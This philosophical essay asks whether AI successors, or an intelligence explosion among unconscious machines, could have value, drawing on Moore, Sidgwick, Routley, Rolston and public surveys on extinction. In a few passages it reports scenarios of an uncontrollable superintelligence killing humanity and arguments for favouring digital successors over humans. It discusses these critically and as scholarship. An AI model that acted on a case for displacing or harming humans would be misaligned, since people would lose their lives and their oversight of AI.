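In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça propose humanoid robots that would learn to imitate us and carry on what is valuable about humanity if climate change or a pandemic were about to wipe us out. In his reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Alexandre Erler questions the value of such robots if they had no experiences. He thinks few of us would want many extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, unaware of what we were doing, even if we wrote brilliantly or mastered chess. If such years would be worth little to us, an unconscious robot's existence is probably worth little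 to the robot. Erler allows that the case for successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

Lavazza and Vilaça largely agree. In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), they say they don't want to hasten extinction and that an AI without consciousness would not preserve the value human beings have. They hope the successors might eventually become conscious, perhaps with the help of lab-grown brain tissue.

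A defender of the total view might say that doubts about consciousness matter less than they seem to. Suppose that artificial successors would have a thousand times as much welfare as humanity if they were conscious, and none if they weren't. Even if the chance that they were conscious was only one in 500, their expected welfare would be twice that of humanity. The defender should then favour replacement, although it would almost certainly leave the Earth with no welfare at all. Many people will see this more as a reason to distrust the total view, or at least to distrust multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities, than as an answer to Erler.

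The sum also leaves out the possibility that the successors, however numerous, would suffer. Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, describes how a superintelligence might create miserable digital minds on a vast scale. It might use suffering to control its own subprograms, much as pain seems to have evolved because it helps control animals' behavior. It might also run detailed simulations of human history, including factory farms. These possibilities are speculative, but so is Shiller's utopia. If a thousandfold increase in welfare is no more likely than a thousandfold increase in suffering, the two cancel out, leaving only the loss of humanity.

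Shiller can say, correctly, that decent designers wouldn't create miserable beings. But his second premise then requires designers who know how to make a mind happy and can check that they have succeeded. There is still no agreed way to tell whether an AI system feels anything.

### Could some beings matter more than people?

So far, artificial minds have counted for more than humans only because they were happier or more numerous. A more unsettling possibility is that one artificial mind might matter more than one human, in the way most people think a human matters more than a frog. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes three ways this might come about.

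The most obvious reason a being might deserve more consideration than a human is that it might have much more of whatever gives humans their standing, such as the capacity for joy or for reasoning about right and wrong. But we don't think that a moody person, who feels more joy and more misery, deserves more consideration than a placid one, or that logicians deserve extra rights. Perhaps everyone above some threshold counts equally. If so, a superhuman AI would be our equal.

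A second possibility is that superhuman beings would have some morally important capacity that we can't imagine, just as a sea turtle can't imagine cryptocurrency. Schwitzgebel admits that he can only describe this abstractly. This possibility is hard to act on because we couldn't recognise the capacity if we encountered it.

If an AI person split into a hundred copies and later merged again, there might also be no correct answer to whether it should count as one person or a hundred. Schwitzgebel thinks we might sometimes treat it as one person and sometimes give it more weight, which would give it partly superhuman standing.

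The threshold is the most natural reply for anyone who believes in human equality, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspicious that the only important threshold should fall between humans and all other animals, with none above us. Defenders of human equality do have a reason to want a threshold besides excluding AI, because without one they would have to rank people by intelligence or sensitivity. Equality wouldn't guarantee that humans came first, however. If a country had ten million human citizens and a billion AI citizens, all of equal standing, human interests could lose most conflicts.

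These puzzles all concern the moral standing of beings with interests. If the machines in an intelligence explosion merged into one vast conscious mind, that mind might matter enormously, because things could go well or badly for it. It would matter just as much if it had come about in some other way.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on nonhuman values

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superintelligence will very probably kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?" by saying that they care about the welfare of minds of any kind, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They even want humanity to build superintelligence some day.

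They object to what they expect an uncontrollable AI to do. It might not be conscious. If it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with flourishing minds, because most possible minds don't care whether other minds flourish. It would take the resources that other civilisations, human or alien, might have used. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns all the humans and aliens for fuel and then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are extremely complex, and no two of the puppets' utterances are alike, so they would meet the request of an engineer who had said he valued complexity. But nobody is watching, and the AI has no feelings.

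Shiller's moral disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is smaller than their conclusions suggest. Shiller imagines successors who are happy because their makers designed them to be. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone yet knows how to choose what a superintelligence will want, so they could accept Shiller's principle about future generations and still oppose building a superintelligence now. They call killing people for the sake of better successors "supervillain behavior", but Shiller also rejects force.

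The claim that protecting people now doesn't really conflict with caring about the distant future depends on a forecast about what an uncontrolled AI would create. Someone who expected it to create trillions of happy minds would face a conflict and have to decide whether those minds could justify the deaths of everyone alive. The forecast may well be right, but caring about nonhuman minds is not evidence for it.

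Caring about nonhuman minds also does not ensure that an AI will care about them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Moret objects that the usual version of this proposal consults only humans who exist now, so hens and digital minds get only as much consideration as those humans would choose to give them. Moret compares this to consulting only men and hoping that, on reflection, they would care enough about women. Supporters can reply that wiser humans would care about animals, and perhaps they would, but animals have more to lose than those humans do if the reply is wrong.

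### What is left of the cosmic arguments

Many arguments about AI that seem to be about the universe are really about very large numbers of individuals. For example, Lavazza and Vilaça borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's idea that if nothing beyond Earth has value, then life here has cosmic significance, and its end might be the end of all value. Kahane is referring to the value of sentient life, which includes the pleasures and pains of dormice as well as the triumphs and horrors of human history. The argument would be much weaker if dormice and humans felt nothing.

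The New York Times reported that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. As a complaint about unfairness, this makes sense only if digital life has interests that Musk was ignoring. Page also predicted that different kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. If "best" means happiest, the prediction is also about individuals, though there is no reason to expect the happiest to win. If it means most intelligent or most powerful, Page needs to explain why it would be good for them to win.

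Anyone who wants to go further has to appeal to something other than the welfare of individuals. They might hold that a universe full of knowledge or beauty would be better than a barren one even if nobody ever experienced either, or that the long development from bacteria to superintelligence has value beyond what it was worth to the bacteria, people and machines along the way. The number of happy minds the future might contain is not evidence for either claim.

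## Can anything be good if it is good for no one?

Anyone who finds value in an explosion among unfeeling machines must think that something can be good without being good for anyone. Philosophers debated this long before anyone worried about AI, mostly through thought experiments about scenery.

### Sidgwick against Moore

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that nothing is good apart from conscious life. In *The Methods of Ethics* he went through the things people commonly call good and found none that seemed good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling". He thought no one would consider it rational to make a beautiful valley that nobody could ever look at. He knew that a painter may work without thinking about who will see the pictures, and that a scientist may care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. He thought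 such devotion was reasonable only if beauty and knowledge made human lives happier or better.

In a later passage Sidgwick went further and argued that only happiness is good for its own sake. He appealed to his own considered judgement and to common sense, arguing that people praise knowledge and beauty roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. For example, people admire science most once it has proved useful. He admitted that this was not a proof, because "several cultivated persons" value knowledge and art independently of pleasure.

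Someone can accept Sidgwick's first claim, that value needs a mind somewhere, and reject his second, that value is only a matter of how well things go for that mind. On this view, an explosion among conscious machines could have process value, but one among unfeeling machines could not.

G. E. Moore attacked both claims in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore and Sidgwick had similar views of what goodness is, so their disagreement was about which things are good.

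Moore challenged the first claim by asking readers to imagine two worlds. One contains what they most admire on Earth, such as mountains, rivers and sunsets, in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth with no redeeming features. No human being has ever lived in or seen either world, or ever could. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could produce nothing of greater value.

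Moore needed only one such case, because Sidgwick's principle is false if the beautiful world is even slightly better. He granted that in any real choice something else would matter more than unseen beauty.

Moore used an argument from Plato against the second claim. Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a lifetime of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or even the awareness that he was pleased. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus gives in. Moore may be right that pleasure is not the only good, but a welfarist who thinks welfare includes more than pleasure can agree with him, because the oyster's life is a poor one for the oyster.

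Moore himself came to doubt that a beautiful world no one sees would be good. Later in *Principia Ethica* he called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of the consciousness of beauty. In 1912 he wrote that nothing seemed to be an intrinsic good unless it contained both some feeling and some other form of consciousness (Lamb 2018, *The Last Man*). By 1942 he thought that no state of affairs could be good unless somebody was having some experience. His change of mind doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that the judgement behind it is not very secure.

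### The isolation test

The two worlds are an application of what Moore called the method of isolation. It works like this:

1. Imagine the thing existing entirely by itself, so that it has no effects on anything else.
2. Ask whether it would be good for the thing to exist. If so, it has value for its own sake, since it has nothing else to be useful for.
3. To compare two things, imagine each existing quite alone and ask which it would be better to have.

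The two futures with the sealed machines are a milder version of this test because both include people. Moore's version would compare a universe containing only the self-improving machines with one containing only the machines that repeat themselves.

Removing everything else can also remove what made a thing valuable. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring for its own sake, but in a universe where her grandmother never existed, it would be just a piece of metal. Someone might value an intelligence explosion as the culmination of centuries of human inquiry. To test that view, we would have to consider the whole history in isolation, including the inquirers, and hold their welfare fixed as before.

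Moore excluded human beings from his worlds but not animals, so the beautiful world might be full of contented animals. Sidgwick's principle allows value wherever there is "some consciousness or feeling", so a fair test has to exclude every creature that feels.

### The last man

The best-known successor to Moore's example comes from the philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan). In a 1973 paper he imagined the last survivor of a worldwide collapse. The man kills every animal and plant he can, perhaps painlessly, "as at the best abattoirs", and nobody will be left to miss them.

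Routley was attacking the principle, which he found throughout Western ethics, that people may do as they wish so long as they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. If "others" means other people, the last man obeys this principle. Routley thought that the last man still acts wrongly, "on environmental grounds", and that we therefore need a different ethic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* describes how the field began in the early 1970s with this kind of challenge, although some environmental ethicists think that an enlightened concern for people is enough.

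Routley judges an act, whereas Moore judged the value of a world. Lamb points out that Routley's early account of the last man does not say that living things have value for their own sake. Routley even considered, without much enthusiasm, a rule against acts that would harm people if any were around. Under such a rule, the last man could act wrongly even if an empty forest had no value. To infer the forest's value from the wrongness of burning it, we also need the premise that burning it is wrong because it destroys something good.

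Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, applied Routley's example to works of art. If everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, would it matter if some great paintings were destroyed at the same time? Benn thought it plausible that anyone who cared about art would also regret the loss of the paintings. His version is a better guide to process value than Routley's because a painting, unlike a forest full of animals, clearly has no welfare.

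### What a welfarist can say

Welfarists often suspect that these examples covertly include an observer. The reader is supposed to imagine a world that nobody sees, but she does so by picturing it, and she enjoys the picture. Moore encourages this by telling her to include whatever she most admires in one world and whatever is most disgusting "to us" in the other. In *Intrinsic Value and the Last Last Man*, Weber (2017) finds a related dilemma in Routley's example. The example may be too close to human concerns to show that nature has value of its own, but if we move it far from those concerns, it's doubtful whether our reactions are a guide to anything.

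We can test whether we are unwittingly imagining an observer in Moore's unseen beautiful world by changing how the world looks. Suppose it would look exquisite to creatures that see infrared light, but like grey sludge to us. If it now seems no better than the heap of filth, then Moore's original version probably attracted us because we enjoyed picturing it.

This objection weakens Moore's evidence but does not show that he was wrong. Someone who imagines a castaway dying in agony on a raft also pictures a scene that nobody else sees, and she is right to think it bad. Picturing a scene discredits a judgement about it only if the judgement depends on how the picture makes us feel. Moore's judgement probably does, at least in part.

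A bolder welfarist might say that value without anyone to value things makes no sense. The philosopher Don Mannison, an early critic of Routley, held that a world without valuers is a world without values. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Richard and Val Routley argue that the ordinary use of words like "value" doesn't require limiting value to humans, so anyone who builds that limit into a definition is making a substantive claim, which others may reject. The same reply works against Mannison if he is relying on a definition. But it only shows that we can sensibly ask whether an unseen canyon has value, and it gives us no reason to think that it does.

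A different response is that we are really condemning the last man's character. He seems to be killing things for fun, and a person who does that is cruel or at least destructive. We might think equally badly of a man who slashes a photograph of his mother, without thinking the photograph is worse off.

Routley tried to block this response with a second example, in which radiation has left a large population unable to have children. These last people humanely kill all the wild animals, empty the seas of fish and turn the remaining forests into quarries or plantations. They may be meeting reasonable needs, or keeping everyone busy so that they worry less about dying out. Routley thought they still behave badly. But a critic might say that they are callous or shortsighted, so their motives could still help explain why their behavior seems wrong.

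A simpler case removes the agent. Suppose the last person dies peacefully, and a year later an asteroid kills every other living thing. Nobody is to blame. If it would still have been better for the asteroid to miss, then the last man's character can't fully explain why the destruction is bad.

Even then, a welfarist can say that the asteroid was bad for the animals. This is the strongest reply to Routley. A painless death still deprives an otter of the years it would have enjoyed, so anyone who counts animal welfare can condemn both the last man and the last people. The same is true of a real case that Routley discussed, which *The ethics of species extinctions* quotes. Whalers had brought the blue whale to the verge of extinction, and he thought that this too was permissible under the principle he was attacking. But a whale can suffer, so a welfarist can object to whaling without valuing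 the species as such. (If most wild animals have lives that contain more suffering than pleasure, a welfarist might have to welcome the asteroid, which few people would find easy.)

Plants are a harder case because a moss doesn't feel anything. Some philosophers think that every living thing has interests, including an interest in staying alive and healthy. If they are right, the last man harms the moss by destroying something that was good for it. If moss has no interests, we can imagine that he has only moss left to destroy, but then fewer people will be sure that he does anything wrong.

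These replies still leave cases like Benn's paintings, which are destroyed by accident after everyone has died. Some people will still think the loss is slightly bad. A welfarist has to say that these people are carrying over an attachment that made sense only while people could look at paintings. That explanation is reasonable, but someone who thinks the paintings had value of their own has no obvious reason to accept it.

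### A civilisation with nobody in it

People who admire technology face the same question in a future that the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence* (2014). Competition among digital workers might favour systems built from efficient parts, none of them conscious. The result, which Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", could be a society more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today, with no one there to enjoy it.

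Bostrom's image of a Disneyland without children makes the question look easier than it is. Disneyland exists for visitors, so it is pointless without them, whereas nobody thinks a canyon exists for hikers. The image also invites comparison with a Disneyland full of happy children, which almost anyone would prefer. To apply Moore's test, we should instead compare Bostrom's empty civilisation with a bare rock of the same size. Someone can think the empty civilisation is a terrible waste, because conscious beings could have lived there, and still think it is a little better than the rock.

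Suppose, however, that she thinks Bostrom's civilisation is no better than the rock. Then she has a reason to reject process value for an explosion without minds, because the civilisation already has the intelligence and complexity that such an explosion would produce. She could reply that only the rise of the civilisation was valuable, and that the finished product is worthless. We can then ask her about a version whose machines are still designing better machines, faster and faster. If she still thinks it no better than the rock, it is hard to see what is left for her to value in an explosion among unfeeling machines.

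If she finds the civilisation worthless because nobody in it is conscious, her objection does not apply to an intelligence explosion among conscious machines. She could then hold something like Moore's later view, that an explosion has value only if somebody is experiencing something, but that its value is more than the welfare of those involved. To see whether she believes this, we could ask her to compare two populations of conscious machines whose lives go equally well, only one of which is undergoing an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's example is no evidence about that comparison, because his civilisation contains no welfare.

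### What people say when asked

Sidgwick and Moore both guessed what other people would think. Psychologists have since asked members of the public about some related issues, though most of these questions concern the end of humanity or the destruction of nature.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of 183 Americans thought human extinction would be bad. To find out why, they asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. They then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. Choosing the second implies that extinction is uniquely bad, since the last fifth of the deaths matters more than the first four fifths.

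Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. The table gives the percentage who thought extinction was uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The full samples contained 1,251 British and 855 American participants.

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people, with no further detail | 23% | 19% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
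| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| Participants read a reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a utopia | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the first row were statistically significant except the American one for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on immediate deaths and suffering and tend to forget the future that extinction would prevent. This fits a concern for individuals, but only the utopia version also told participants that extinction would mean losing all human knowledge and culture forever. Some participants may have been reacting to that loss as well as to the loss of happy lives.

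A newer study gives a little more support to the idea that people care about something besides welfare. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two samples in the United States (185 and 251 people) and one in China (143 people). In each sample, 66–70% said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those dying. On average, they thought extinction would be bad even if it involved no suffering.

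Of these reasons, the loss of progress is the closest to process value, but it is ambiguous. A person may want medical research to continue because it cures people, or she may think the long human effort to understand the world would be worth continuing even if it made nobody better off. If she says only that losing progress would be bad, we can't tell which she means.

Research on nature has a similar problem. Owe and colleagues report that studies generally find people do value animals and other parts of nature for their own sake. But they warn that some studies measure only whether people care about nature, or what they would pay to protect it, without distinguishing whether they value it for its own sake or because it is useful.

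In *The moral significance of protecting environmental and cultural objects*, Bastian, Crimston and colleagues (2023) tried to separate intrinsic value from concern for welfare. In their first study, 98 online participants read definitions of intrinsic and extrinsic value and then rated 22 things, arranged in pairs such as an original Picasso and a print of one, or a sea turtle and turtle meat. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the wrongness of destroying the items chosen for their intrinsic value at 5.8 on average, against 3.6 for their counterparts. They also thought that destroying the first group would matter more to other people and cause the things themselves more pain. The difference in wrongness remained after statistical adjustment for these ratings, so concern for welfare, as the researchers measured it, does not explain all of it. But defining intrinsic value before asking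 about wrongness may have encouraged participants to connect the two.

In *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings*, Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022) presented an updated version of the last man case to 1,508 people in Singapore, chosen to match the population in age, gender, race, income and region. Participants read about a war that kills every human but one. Shortly before dying, the survivor sets a device that destroys all other life 1,000 months later. In one version humans had always depended on nature, and in the other they no longer did. Participants rated how wrong the act was and how far they agreed with statements about the value of ecosystems, sentient beings and living things that cannot feel.

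The best predictor of thinking the act wrong was believing that sentient beings have value in themselves. This is a problem for anyone who uses the last man to defend mindless value, because it suggests that many people who condemn him are thinking of the animals. It doesn't prove that they are, since someone who values animals may also value forests, and the last man destroys both. A version with only plants left would be more informative.

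None of these researchers asked about an intelligence explosion. They could describe the two futures with the sealed machines and ask people which is better. Attitudes to human extinction or old forests are a poor substitute, because people have had much longer to become attached to humanity and forests.

### What popular agreement can show

Even a perfect survey would not settle whether an explosion has value, because counting responses doesn't show which one is right. Mannison made this objection to the last man argument in the 1970s. He asked what we can say to those who don't feel that the last man acts wrongly, even if most people do.

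Surveys can still help researchers support, undermine or revise philosophical theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* explains. Sidgwick claimed that nobody would think it rational to create beauty that no one could contemplate, and a survey could show that he was wrong about what people think. Surveys could also help explain where a judgement comes from. If people stopped condemning the last man when the scenario included no animals, philosophers could no longer cite their condemnation as evidence that plants or rocks have value of their own.

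Agreement is also better evidence when people have thought about the question and would stick to their answers. In the British sample, a short reminder about the long-term future more than doubled the share who thought human extinction uniquely bad. People's first answers about an intelligence explosion would probably be at least as easy to change, since most people have never considered it in this way.

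If nine in ten people concluded after careful thought that the sealed machines achieved nothing worthwhile, someone who believes in process value could still say they were mistaken without contradicting herself. But she could not expect to persuade them by describing the machines again and asking them to reconsider.

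## Can a whole or a process have value that its members lack?

Someone who believes in process value can agree that each unfeeling machine in an intelligence explosion is worth nothing and still think that the explosion is worth something. Wholes often have qualities that their parts lack. Heathwood (2013) points out in *Organic Unities* that adding an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. If final value sometimes works this way, a welfarist can't dismiss the explosion's value just by showing that no single machine has any.

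### Organic unities

Moore made this idea famous in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He warned that we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts, and he called a whole "organic" when the two differ. We can write this as

V(whole) = ΣV(parts) + V(relations)

where the last term is whatever the arrangement of the parts adds or takes away. People who think that value simply adds up hold that the last term is always zero.

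Moore's own example was the awareness of beauty, which he valued far above unseen beauty. Awareness alone can't account for the difference, since being aware of something dull has little value. If a sunset and bare awareness are worth 1 each, and a woman's awareness of the sunset is worth 50, then the relation between the sunset and her awareness contributes 48.

Malicious pleasure is a harder case for simple addition. Suppose a bully enjoys his victim's pain, the pain is worth −10, and the pleasure is worth 4. By addition the total is −6, so his enjoyment improves the situation. Most people would say it makes things worse, or at least no better. If so, the last term has to be −4 or lower.

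Heathwood describes two ways to keep simple addition. Kant thought that happiness is good only when it belongs to someone with a good will, so the bully's pleasure is not worth 4. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that the state of being pleased is too incomplete to have any value unless it includes what one is pleased about. Either reply removes the positive number that caused the problem for addition. Philosophers still disagree about how many cases such replies can handle, and *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on Moore's whole principle.

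Even if Moore was right, these examples give little support to the idea that a process can have value without minds, because the bully, his victim and the woman watching the sunset all feel something. An explosion among unfeeling machines would be valuable only if the whole had positive value when the values of its parts added up to zero. Moore thought this was possible, but he said only that "it seems as if" things with no value of their own might make up a valuable whole. His principle also doesn't tell us which wholes are valuable, so it allows even a heap of sand to be very good or very bad.

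Moore's distinction between a part and a means is more useful. A dentist's drill is a means to healthy teeth, and if teeth healed themselves, we would lose nothing by doing without it. The slow movement of a symphony is a part, because without it we would have a different piece of music. We can ask whether the early machines in an intelligence explosion are parts or means. Suppose the last machine could have come into existence fully formed, with all its discoveries. If nothing valuable would be missing, the earlier machines were only a means to it. Anyone who thinks the process itself has value has to say that something valuable would be missing.

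### The shape of a history

Some people think that the order of events can make a whole better or worse. Suppose a civilisation lasts for four generations, whose welfare could be either 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both histories add up to 10, but many people think the rising one is better. In *The Shape of History*, Masny considers a version in which the same people exist in both histories and fare equally well, only at different times, so neither history is better for anyone.

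One might explain the preference by giving later welfare more weight. If the four generations have weights of 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, the rising history scores 12 and the falling one scores 11. But then a toothache in the fourth generation is worse than an equally painful one in the first, which is hard to believe. Another explanation counts everyone's welfare equally and treats improvement as good in itself, so the rising history is worth 10 plus a bonus. The Austrian philosopher Franz Brentano believed something like this. Only this second explanation treats the history as an organic unity.

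Philosophers have argued more about the shape of a single life. In *Well-Being and Time*, David Velleman compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in contentment with one that goes the other way. He thinks the improving life can be better even if both contain the same total of momentary well-being, because later events change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, winning an election makes a politician's years of struggle worthwhile in a way that winning the lottery and retiring would not, even if he ended up just as comfortable.

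A welfarist can agree that the shape of a life matters and still deny that the shape of a history does. Velleman is talking about what makes a life better for the person who lives it, and nobody lives through the whole history of a civilisation. A farmer in the first generation has a welfare of 1 whether her descendants do better or worse, unless she cares about them.

She can also explain why the rising history seems better. In real life, people who expect improvement are hopeful, and people who see their society collapsing are afraid. The numbers already include hope and fear, but that is hard to keep in mind. The numbers may also be wrong. According to *A new well-being atomism*, the value of a life depends only on the value of its moments, but an account of momentary well-being can capture the relationships between moments that critics say such views miss. Similarly, if the fourth generation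 is better off because it completes something its ancestors began, perhaps its welfare should have been set at 5 from the start.

Masny rejects the bonus for improvement for a different reason. He borrows a case from Johann Frick in which each generation of humans lays eggs and dies before the next one hatches. In one history, storms and earthquakes gradually become rarer, so each generation is luckier than the last. In another, they become more common. Masny thinks the two histories are equally good. He says the same about two histories that differ only in whether fruit and vegetables get tastier or blander over the centuries.

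Both cases are persuasive. Masny concludes that a history's shape matters only when it is connected to passing on and sustaining valuable parts of human culture, such as traditions, works of art, shared projects and relations of equality. Improvement is therefore usually, but not always, better than decline.

Valuing a rising curve of welfare gives no reason to prefer the future with the sealed machines' explosion. Everyone is as well off at each moment in one future as in the other, so the two curves are identical. Anyone who prefers the explosion because it is an improvement must value improvement in something other than welfare.

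### From the land ethic to systemic value

Environmental philosophers have long attributed value to wholes that have no welfare. Aldo Leopold, an American forester and ecologist, proposed a "land ethic" in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He said that a thing is right when it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of ...", and wrong when it tends otherwise. This community includes soil, water and plants as well as animals. If too many deer are stripping a hillside bare, shooting some of them can be right even though it is bad for the deer. (Tom Regan called this sort of thinking "environmental fascism", because of what it might allow people to do to individuals.)

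Leopold's principle would be an odd basis for welcoming an intelligence explosion. It is a principle for preserving an existing community, and an explosion in which each generation of machines replaces the last would be extremely unstable.

The philosopher J. Baird Callicott defended the land ethic by arguing that valuing species and ecosystems is a natural next step in the history of morality. Human concern has spread from families and tribes to nations and then to humanity, as people came to see themselves as members of larger communities. Ecology shows that we also belong to a community of living things. In *Intrinsic Value in Nature* (1995) he says we know intrinsic value exists the same way we know consciousness exists, by introspection. If someone asks you what good you are, you notice that you value yourself apart from any use you might have.

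Callicott holds that people are the source of nature's value, though they can value a giant sequoia for its own sake. On his view, an intelligence explosion that nobody valued would have no value. His argument from community also doesn't obviously extend to the sealed machines, since nobody depends on them or shares a life with them. He would have more reason to extend it to an explosion that changed the world people lived in.

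Holmes Rolston objects that if a sequoia has value only when a person admires it, as he reads Callicott, then the value comes from outside the tree and "intrinsic" is the wrong word. Rolston (1994), in *Value in Nature and the Nature of Value*, starts with a mother bat, which values the insects she catches and the pup she feeds whether or not anyone is watching. He then argues that a tree benefits from sunlight and defends itself against bacteria, so it has a good of its own even though it feels nothing. A bear species, similarly, maintains its form of life through successive individual bears. For ecosystems, he thinks the usual choice between intrinsic and instrumental value no longer works very well, so he introduces a third kind, "systemic value".

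Systemic value is the value of a system that produces valuable things. Over geological time, evolution turned a planet with no species into one with five million or more, including animals that can feel pleasure and people who can reflect on where they came from. Rolston asks why we should value these products but not the process that produced them. He says it would be foolish to value golden eggs and disvalue the goose that lays them, and a mistake to value the goose only as a means to eggs.

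Rolston's account of systemic value is the closest existing model for valuing an intelligence explosion. As in evolution, the machines in an explosion would produce new kinds of things with nobody directing the whole, and each generation would make the next possible. Rolston says there can be "achievement without achievers" and "value without valuers". If evolution has systemic value because it led from bacteria to philosophers, perhaps an explosion that leads to something greater than philosophers has it too.

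### Is a producer's value more than instrumental?

Rolston often writes "value-able" with a hyphen, meaning able to value things or, in the case of a system, able to produce value. But something can produce value without being valuable for its own sake. An insulin factory produces value, but if diabetes disappeared, few people would want to keep the factory running for its own sake.

The goose is also a misleading example, because she is an animal with a life of her own. That gives us a reason to value her for her own sake, even if she never lays an egg. If a machine that produced golden eggs broke down, we would regret losing the eggs, but it's not clear that we should regret anything else.

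Adding the value of the producer to the value of the product has a further problem. Velleman observes in *Well-Being and Time* that if a means had extra value just because it led to something good, we ought to pursue our goals in the most roundabout way, since each extra step would add value. By the same reasoning, an intelligence explosion that took a thousand generations of machines to find a cure for malaria would be better than one that took ten, even if the cure arrived on the same day.

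If good products gave a process value of its own, bad products, such as malaria in the case of evolution, should give it negative value. Rolston acknowledges that most young animals are born to die early, and that natural selection is "rather careless with individuals". He still thinks the process is good, and he may be right, but to show this he would have to weigh its good products against its bad ones. Judged the same way, an intelligence explosion that ended in machines devoted to making paperclips might have negative value.

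*Instrumental Value in Nature as a Basis for the Intrinsic Value* (Elliot 2005) discusses the inference from instrumental to intrinsic value. Critics have objected that it seems bizarre that being useful could make a thing valuable for its own sake. But this seems to happen in some cases. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Many people would want to keep the pen for its own sake because of what it was once used for, though nobody needs it to sign anything now.

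If Lincoln's pen can have this sort of value, evolution is a stronger candidate, because it produced everyone who has ever cared about anything. But the pen matters because emancipation mattered, and nobody would treasure it if Lincoln had used it only for routine paperwork. Similarly, an intelligence explosion could have this sort of value only if it produced something important. The sealed machines produce discoveries that nobody ever uses or hears about, so we would first have to decide whether those discoveries have any value.

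Owe and colleagues classify theories of nonhuman value by whether they value individuals, wholes such as species and ecosystems, or more abstract things such as diversity. Leopold and Rolston value wholes. Two other writers they survey come closer to valuing a process. Bruce Tonn thinks the continuing evolutionary story of life on Earth has the greatest intrinsic value, and that people should eventually carry it into space. Mark Lupisella suggests the universe itself might have intrinsic value because it is evolutionary and creative.

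Hardly anyone has applied these ideas to machines. Owe and colleagues point out that if ecosystems are valuable for their creativity and webs of relationships, artificial ecosystems might be too. But many environmental philosophers value nature because humans haven't altered it, and an intelligence explosion in a computing centre could hardly meet that standard. Rolston calls the Earth "the most valuable entity of all", and Tonn wants life to continue indefinitely. If an intelligence explosion led superintelligent machines to cover the planet with solar panels and kill everything underneath, both would count that as a terrible loss, however creative the machines were.

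### Humanity as a shared undertaking

Human history may be a more promising example of a valuable whole, because people take part in it deliberately. In a 1978 essay on maximising happiness, Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a great shame if the human adventure came to an end. He described this as a personal preference and did not claim that a moral principle required the adventure to continue. Robert Adams went further in his 1989 review of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, describing the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes the search for knowledge, the arts, the attempt to build a fairer society, and the raising of children who will have children of their own.

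Samuel Scheffler argues that our own lives depend on this project more than we realise. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* describes two of Scheffler's thought experiments. In the first, you will live to a normal age, but you know that everyone on Earth will die thirty days after you do. Scheffler thinks many of your activities would then seem pointless. A cancer researcher, for instance, would be looking for a cure that soon nobody would need. In the second, everyone becomes infertile, so humanity dies out although nobody dies early. Scheffler thinks people would still despair, which suggests they care about more than the deaths of their own friends and children.

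Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity itself has final value, and that this is a reason to keep it going. His argument does not rely on adding up the happiness of the people who would be born.

Of these four, Frick makes the clearest claim that a whole has value of its own. Bennett reports a preference, and Adams gives a reason that will move people who share the commitment. As Danaher uses Scheffler's argument, the existence of later generations matters "because of how it affects us", so a welfarist who counts meaning as part of welfare can accept most of the argument. The mayfly world helps to show how Adams's view differs from Frick's. Mayfly people inherit nothing from their parents, so they have no project that lasts from one generation to the next. If it would still be a pity for them to die out, beyond the loss of their happiness, then humanity matters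 apart from any shared project.

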